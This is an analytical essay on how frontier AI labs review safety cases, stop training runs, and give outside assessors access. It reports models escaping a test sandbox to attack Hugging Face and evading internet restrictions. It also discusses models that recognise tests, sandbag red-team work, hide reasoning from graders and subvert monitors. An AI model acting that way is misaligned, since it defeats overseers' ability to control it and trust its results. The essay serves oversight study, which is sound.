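A single team at OpenAI used to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded this preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work by subject, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves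 itself. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August, saying it had not disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both accounts describe an arrangement in which each subject has an owner inside an existing team, though they differ over the word "disbanded".

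Specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner and can fix them more easily. The Next Web points out that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. Placing specialists with engineers may therefore improve the checking within each branch of a safety argument. But a step that no branch owner checks could be missed, because no single team now sees the whole argument.

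Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still check that step, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical level, and it did not say who made the decision. When one named team was responsible for such decisions, regulators and staff at least knew whom to ask.

### A separate route for training runs

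A model can do damage long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results.

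The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express gives some of the detail:

- For alignment, the aim is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. AI agents and human reviewers clean up the training tasks, and the developer adjusts the automatic graders to penalise cheating. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets levels at which this blocks further progress. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earned marks for its reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.
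- For containment, red teams use partly trained versions of frontier models to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. They also attack every service that the model could touch during training. The developer keeps records of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite.
- For monitoring, software should miss as little known misbehaviour as possible. Urgent alerts go to a person on call, and the affected run can pause automatically.

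Different people would have to judge each part of the safety case, because someone who can tell whether a grader rewards cheating may know little about network security. The parts also share a weakness. A model that recognises tests might behave well in the alignment tests and deliberately underperform when a red team uses it to test the sandbox.

The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, describes how a finished case would move towards approval:

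1. Another member of the team writes a dissent. This person looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team has to respond to the dissent.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a procedure to pause every affected run.

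The Safety and Security Committee and other internal oversight bodies would be able to read the case, and auditors would get enough access to test whether it is sound. The senior leader in charge of a run would be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in the leader's performance review.

An individual veto is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend. If three reviewers judged independently and each stopped a bad run half the time, one bad run in eight would get past all three. But they would all read the same case and the same dissent, so a fault that neither mentions would probably get past everyone. The head of safety would also be judging her own staff's evidence if the leaders for cyber and biological risk still report to her.

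thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. Technical staff are an attractive addition, because some of them would have translucent dependence on evidence that is opaque to a vice-president. The price would be more stopped runs that were in fact safe.

The guidelines also call for a statement of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. thezvi worries that listing risks one by one covers only those somebody thought of. He also thinks any attempt at harmful behaviour should count as a misalignment incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. That seems right for a safety case, because a blocked escape is evidence against the alignment claim even though it supports the containment claim. A company that recorded only successful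 escapes would miss that evidence.

Another proposal addresses withdrawn results. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI should be able to identify everything that later used a misaligned model, so that it can undo the effects. For example, OpenAI might have used such a model to grade or generate training data for the next one. The second model's safety case would then depend on the first model, even if the diagram did not show that link.

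### Which parts are in force

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. But at the end of September the company was already putting the practices in the guidelines into effect, according to 卜, and expected to keep revising them.

The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service, already in use at OpenAI, that gives every research job its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it requests permission from this service, called Control Room. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request and the output ends within 35 seconds. A second model monitors frontier models during training and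 can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop until it is working again.

Any job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, must also have an approved safety justification. This rule makes approval much harder to forget or postpone, but an approved justification may still be poor.

| Procedure at OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|
| Review by the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board committee | In force under the 2025 framework |
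| Approved safety justification for agentic research jobs | In force |
| Stopping a research job within 35 seconds | In force |
| Written dissents, individual vetoes, responsibility in performance reviews | Recommended in September 2026, when OpenAI was putting its guidelines into practice |
| A framework that codifies the training guidelines | Still in preparation in September 2026 |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |

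The 2025 framework may change soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff use of a model or its release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, follows a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, another Chinese-language report, OpenAI is introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company accepts that this will slow its releases.

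Each stage needs a new review because the assumptions change. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live access to the internet. Once staff start using a model, they can give it much more access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. A containment claim that was true throughout training may therefore be false as soon as internal use begins. OpenAI says it then relies more on alignment and live monitoring, so the alignment evidence matters more just as the model gets more opportunities to do harm.

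### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic used to require something close to a safety case once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had dealt with them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

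If a laboratory has to argue that a model is safe only once the model reaches a threshold, the people who decide whether it has reached the threshold also determine whether that argument is required. They have a reason to decide that it hasn't, because reaching the threshold creates work and delay. Anthropic made this decision matter less by writing the sabotage report whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

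Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for handling catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the reports come out every three to six months. They include facts about the models, how the models could cause harm, the evidence, the safeguards, a risk analysis and a review of past decisions.

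Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* notes that Anthropic drafts these reports itself and that its executives must approve them. GovAI's commentary on the policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Marginal risk is the extra danger that Anthropic's model creates, given what other companies are already doing.

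Marginal risk deserves this extra scrutiny because it lets a company proceed with a dangerous model. If rival models already give attackers the same help, one more may add little risk. But each company can make the same argument about the others, so they could all go ahead while the total risk stayed unacceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to say so publicly, and the directors and trustees who agreed would share the responsibility.

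Some of the challenge comes from outside the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. GovAI says that such a review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company has also "significantly redacted" the report. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, which matters because a company could otherwise choose lenient ones.

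Anthropic employees can report breaches of the policy internally. In February 2026 the company expanded the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help a specialist who notices something odd outside her own field and isn't sure it matters.

An older self-assessment by Anthropic shows the kind of fault that internal review can find. In October 2024 the company reviewed the first year of its policy and reported that one round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as allowing several attempts, and so might have understated what the model could do. The policy had also called for a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In one area the testers had not designed their tests to establish that margin, and the company's methods could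 not confidently make such predictions. The policy's writers had assumed that the testers could deliver something they could not, a mismatched interface assumption inside a single company. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, though it was assessing its own work.

The Roadmaps have a similar limitation, because a company can meet a goal to launch a project without learning anything from it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It seems to have recognised the limitation, since it replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

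Version 3.1 of the policy allows the company to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when the policy does not require a pause. The decision to pause therefore often depends on the executives' judgement.

### Google DeepMind's safety case review

Google DeepMind's process starts with early-warning tests. If a model does well enough on them, the company estimates the risk without safeguards, applies safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The last steps Samadi describes are risk acceptance and safety cases. Under the 2026 framework, only models at a critical level need a supplemental safety case, so most test results never become part of one.

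An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, had an internal governance body judge whether the safety case was adequate before a model with a critical capability went on general release. It named internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that approve the company's plans. A council can bring several kinds of expertise to a case, but it also makes it harder to tell which person is accountable for the decision, especially if outsiders do not know how each member voted.

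The scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest public example of who writes safety cases. The researchers who designed the stealth and awareness tests also wrote the argument based on those tests. They understood the evidence better than anyone else, but they also had an incentive to believe that their tests measured the right things. The most thorough published challenge came later, from outside the company.

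These policies have much in common, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The policies differ mostly in who has to do what.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The training team for a training run; subject specialists for a release | Company staff | In the scheming case, the researchers who designed the tests |
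| Internal challenger | A colleague who writes a dissent; the Safety Advisory Group | Employees who report breaches of the policy | The governance body that reviews the case |
| Decision-maker | Leadership for a release; several senior reviewers for a training run | Executives, joined by the board and the Trust when marginal risk is part of the reason | The governance body |
| Who can stop a run | Any one of the senior reviewers, under the guidelines; the monitoring model, through Control Room | The company, whenever it thinks a pause appropriate | The governance body can hold back a release; the holder of the power over training is less clear |
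| What the company publishes | Its frameworks and guidelines, safety reports at launch, and findings on serious incidents under the guidelines | Risk Reports with some redactions, Roadmaps, and a log of changes to the policy | Its framework, reports on particular models, and the scheming case |

(The Google DeepMind column relies on the 2025 framework for the governance body.)

OpenAI's guidelines describe in the most detail who may object and who may refuse, but some of what they describe is a recommendation. Anthropic's policy is stronger on publication and gives a formal role to a body outside management. A company that combined the two would have a named person write the strongest case against a training run, and trustees who could send that document to outside reviewers.

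### When authors argue for safety

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and others object that writing a safety case draws people into arguing for safety. This can happen without anyone lying. Someone asked to show that a release is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to stop once they have enough. They will read an ambiguous test result in light of what they have already written. By the time a doubt appears, they may have spent months on the argument and know that their colleagues are waiting to launch.

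The scheming case gives the objection some support, though less than one might expect. It disclosed half of the defeaters that the outside reviewers later listed, yet concluded that the model was safe without estimating the risk that those doubts left. An author can therefore disclose individual doubts and still judge their combined risk too leniently.

A written dissent is the most direct remedy in OpenAI's guidelines. It gives one person a reason to find faults, and it leaves a record. If something goes wrong, investigators can see whether anyone predicted it and how the training team replied. The dissenter's own estimate of the risk may be more useful than the objections. Suppose the authors put the chance of a serious incident at one in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at one in 100. A leader who thinks each is equally likely to be right should act as if the chance were about one in 200,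 which is half the dissenter's estimate but 50 times the authors'.

As 卜 describes it, though, the dissenter is on the same team and writes only after the case is complete. The dissenter therefore probably shares the writers' training, their deadline and some of their mistakes. OpenAI could get a more independent view with little extra work by asking the dissenter for a list of worries on the day the writing starts, in line with Barrett and colleagues' advice to reviewers. It could also choose the dissenter from another team, although an outsider would take longer to understand the run. The rounds of separate challengers that Barrett, Fox and their colleagues propose would provide both early criticism and an outside view, but would take more work.

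Making a senior leader answerable for the safety case should also help, because the leader then has a personal stake in whether the argument is sound. But the leader's incentives depend on what the performance review rewards. If leaders are marked down for every reported incident, the easiest way to get a good review is to reduce the number of reports. The company would need to give credit for problems that a team finds early, and perhaps for runs that the team decides not to start.

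Anthropic's Risk Reports address the bias differently, by asking writers to say how large the risk is rather than to show that it is low, as a safety case does. A writer who reports a high risk has therefore still done the job. thezvi describes the aim as candour about the whole picture, even where a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms. This is probably the better task to set, but writers are still under pressure because they know that the executives who read the report want to release the model.

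These remedies all depend on people who are willing to write down unwelcome things. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had been a leader of its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that they themselves had acted within the norms of the time. They denied leaking to the press and asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

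OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged critical debate, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An outsider cannot tell from the two public statements who is right about the dismissals.

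The effect on dissent depends only partly on who is right. An employee who is unsure what she may share may understate her objections in a written dissent, and her readers will find the mild wording reassuring. Clear written rules about what staff may share, and with whom, would let a company punish real breaches without frightening the people whose objections it needs.

### Robinson's criticism of the pace of launches

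David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. CNA quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary.

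He directed much of his criticism at iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which become less tolerable as models grow more capable. He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. He also wants them to hire safety experts from such industries.

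Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. A single round of outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months of part-time work. A company launching at that rate could complete one such review per launch but would have almost no time to change anything before the next launch. The gaps can also be much shorter. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

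An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. There is good evidence for the second claim. After a model in training got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

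The first half of OpenAI's answer is harder to accept. The 11-day halt came after a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. Both were corrections made after a failure, which is what Robinson objects to. The cancelled release fits OpenAI's answer better, because testing found the fault before any customer used the model.

Some of the company's changes are the kind Robinson asks for. For instance, Control Room blocks frontier models when it breaks down, so one engineer's error there should stop work rather than remove a safeguard. But the schedule will also need to leave time for the dissents and vetoes. If the launch date is fixed before the dissenter starts reading, the training team can address only the objections it has time for.

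## What outside assessors check and what they take on trust

An outside assessor has no launch to prepare for, so she can press an objection that a dissenter on the training team might drop. But she sees only what the laboratory lets her see, and she usually has to accept some of its results to reach a conclusion about the rest. A safety case that cites her report therefore needs to show which results she checked and which she took on trust.

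### Five ways to treat a laboratory's result

In the invented release, the evidence for the monitoring claim is that the software flagged 388 of 400 staged conversations. An assessor could treat that result in any of these ways:

| What the assessor does | What her report can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes the trial with conversations she wrote herself | Her own figure for the software she tested | Customers may get a different version |
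| Inspects the raw records of the 400 conversations | The 97% agrees with the records | The company may have left records out |
| Questions the staff who ran the trial | An explanation of their choices, and leads to follow up | The staff may be mistaken, loyal or afraid |
| Accepts a formal attestation, a signed statement from the company | Somebody answers for the result | The statement may be false, and no outsider has tested it |
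| Marks the result unchecked | Nothing about the result, but readers know where the gap is | Anything |

An attestation gives the assessor someone to hold accountable, which separates trust from mere reliance. It adds no independent evidence, so its value depends largely on the consequences of signing a false one.

METR combined several of these methods when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. If any of those answers were wrong, METR's scores would still be accurate, but they might mean something different.

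The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that leading laboratories set up, says that outside assessments can add to a company's own safety process but not replace it. Internal teams know their systems in depth, while outsiders bring independent methods. The Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods.

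Suppose the company's two virologists chose the wrong laboratory steps. A confirmatory assessor might find that the testers ran all 60 tasks correctly and reported the scores honestly. An assessor who brought her own virologists and wrote new tasks would have a better chance of noticing that mistake, but she would learn little about whether the company keeps honest records.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to examine areas such as laboratory planning, cyberattacks and scheming. Testers like these can measure what a model does, but if they have access only to the model, they must take the company's word for how it trained the model and whether customers will get the same one.

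### What financial auditors may rely on

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company has subsidiaries in many countries and a different firm audits each one. Under ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, the auditor who signs the group's audit opinion remains responsible for it. She has to make sure that the other auditors are competent and independent, and to direct and review their work. American rules also let her divide the responsibility with another firm, but then she has to disclose this in her report and state how much of the group the other firm audited.

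An auditor who needs a specialist, such as someone to value a mine, has to judge whether the specialist is competent and objective. The auditor also has to understand enough of the specialist's field to decide whether the assumptions and methods used are reasonable. This is close to what Andersen calls interlocking expertise in science.

Auditors must also obtain written statements from a company's managers, but under the standards these are not sufficient evidence by themselves. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence about something important has to qualify her opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole.

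Under the arrangements AI laboratories have announced so far, no outsider does the group auditor's job. Each assessor examines a part, and the company itself decides whether the system as a whole is safe. Auditors also have legal powers. In Britain, for instance, an auditor has a legal right to see a company's books and to require explanations from its staff, whereas an assessor invited by an AI laboratory gets only the access the laboratory agrees to.

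Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A company's attestation can't support a claim at AAL-4, because a deceptive company would sign a false one.

### From reading a report to working inside

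Outside assessors disrupt a laboratory least when they review a document it has already written. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that Anthropic reviewed the pilot report internally and METR reviewed it externally. Internal reviewers can more easily look up the records behind a claim, but they work for the company whose risk they are judging. Internal and external reviewers both start from the written report, so either could miss a danger it leaves out.

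METR also planned to assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI, instead of assessing one model at a time. It would use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects and information it requested from the companies, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. This could catch problems that safety cases for separate models might miss, such as the possibility, raised by Barrett and colleagues, that a model might weaken the company's defences before a more dangerous successor arrives. But METR would still depend on the companies to answer its requests fully.

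A METR researcher later spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The researcher tested the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Someone with only Anthropic's description of that software could have questioned its design but not tried to get past it.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI required them to be accompanied on site and to use devices it supplied, which never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses in the systems meant to monitor and restrict OpenAI's agents.

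OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, and they had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pilot is strong evidence that the monitoring had faults in July, because two outside researchers who could read the code found them. Readers have only OpenAI's word that the faults are gone, so a safety case that depends on that claim should include a retest. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The version described in the summary was at least three months old when the summary came out.

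Another investigation that summer had better terms for publication. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted passages, but they know that METR has judged their importance and is answerable for that judgement. The pilot's summary has no similar statement, so its readers cannot tell whether a topic is missing because it was unimportant or because it was redacted.

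### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The people they send are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a laboratory with access to non-public models, data or staff.

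thezvi quotes most of the terms from the announcements, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access. The agreements use the word "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training.

| Assessor | Claim or question examined | Access | Duration or extent | Publication rights |
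|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training did not encourage subversion; strong tests do not bring it out; models have not attempted it in internal use; the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training results, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
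| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers who can give context | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
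| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | A continuing collaboration | Lessons as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR may set its own priorities within the selected run, so it can search where it expects trouble and change the search when it finds something. It does not have to rely on a random sample, which could easily miss rare misbehaviour.

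Apollo's four claims depend on one another. Monitoring records might show no attempts at subversion because there were none, or because the software missed them. The claim about internal use is therefore only as strong as the evidence that Apollo, or somebody else, could detect an attempt. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, but not yet on its scope.

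Many other claims fall outside the four assessments. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a safety case for training covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The November assessments deal mostly with alignment and partly with monitoring. None of the four is meant to test whether the closed environment around a model would hold, though that kind of safeguard failed in July.

For a public release, the gap is wider. None of the four agreements covers these claims from the invented case:

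- that the test tasks include the steps that stop an untrained person from making a biological weapon;
- that the training data contained no relevant laboratory protocols;
- that no outsider can copy the model.

OpenAI's other outside testing can help with claims about dangerous abilities, but it is hard to see how testers who have access only to the model could establish the claim about copying. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its task is to judge the alignment tests. So no outside assessor will check whether all the claims together justify a decision, and no branch owner inside the company checks this either.

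### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that for two weeks the automatic graders rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could look for the change in the training records and publish it as its own finding. If the records were inconclusive, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and say it had been unable to establish whether training encouraged subversion. It still could not publish what the engineer had said.

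Such a rule makes sense because the engineer might have misremembered, or might have been describing an experiment that never affected the main run. Staff may also speak more freely if their casual remarks will not appear in a public report. And a company finds it harder to disown a formal attestation than an employee's comment.

OpenAI has an incentive to attest to reassuring information and to hesitate over the rest. Suppose employees tell Apollo five reassuring facts and five worrying ones, and Apollo can confirm two of each from the records. If OpenAI attests to the other three reassuring facts but refuses to attest to the other three worrying ones, the public report will contain five reassuring facts and two worrying ones. Readers can allow for this only if Apollo tells them about the three refusals.

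Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo is also allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which METR and Redwood could not do freely in the July pilot.

A financial auditor would have to react more strongly to a refusal. If managers will not give her a written statement she requested, she must reconsider how far to rely on their other statements, and the refusal may change her audit opinion. Apollo could likewise refuse to endorse any of its four claims for which a missing attestation might hide contrary evidence.

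OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might be unfavourable. Apollo can't easily verify OpenAI's reason for withholding material it hasn't seen, so it mostly has to take this promise on trust.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them.

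These limits matter most for problems that an outside assessor does not know to look for. She can ask for the record of a particular training run, but she cannot ask about a concern she has never heard of. She might learn of it from Slack messages or from an engineer outside the approved group, though the engineer may be unwilling to speak if the company will hear about the conversation first.

OpenAI answered that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people it has not yet approved, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

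Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of assessors' teams, chooses which of its own staff they may meet, and offers each group different terms. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Different terms can be reasonable, since studying model internals and reviewing tests have different requirements. Control over who does the assessing is a more serious problem, because a company could use it to keep out its most persistent critics.

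METR had said in October that an assessor would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

Some of the assessors also say OpenAI fell short. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

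The critics are right that these agreements do not deliver what Altman promised, but the assessments can still have value. If Apollo thoroughly examines one part of one model's training, a safety case can cite that work for that part. The danger is that a company will cite a narrow assessment as support for a much broader claim, or treat an inconclusive result as a pass. For example, if Apollo cannot tell whether models attempt subversion, the claim that they do not is still unchecked.

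The dispute is connected to OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the dismissals followed an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

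Outside assessors depend on employees who understand both organisations and can tell them which records exist and which question to ask next. After the dismissals, staff may answer only the questions that assessors put to them. A list of staff approved to talk to assessors might help, since the people on it at least know that they are allowed to talk. It does not help an employee who has noticed something wrong but is not on the list.

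Korbak and Balesni both think OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Both men have first-hand knowledge and a grievance. The published terms support their view of how far OpenAI is from meeting the pledge, but don't show whether it intends to close the gap.

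OpenAI and Transluce intend Transluce's second assessment to include more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. With the information about release decisions, an outsider could start to check whether OpenAI acts on its evidence.

### Anthropic, Accenture and the question of who pays

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The evaluators will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

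Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. This access would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, a task that none of OpenAI's four agreements includes. But Anthropic also says that many details are undecided and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Its description states what it intends to do and does not show that Accenture has verified any particular claim.

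Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the two companies formed a group of 30,000 people to train on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and help clients use it. In March 2026, Accenture also announced a security product that uses Claude. Earlier in the year, it had forecast that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in the following year.

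On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
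- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. A report that Claude is dangerous could damage Accenture's sales of services that use Claude, even if Anthropic pays the same fee whatever the evaluators find. Faculty's staff may be honest and still find it easier to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

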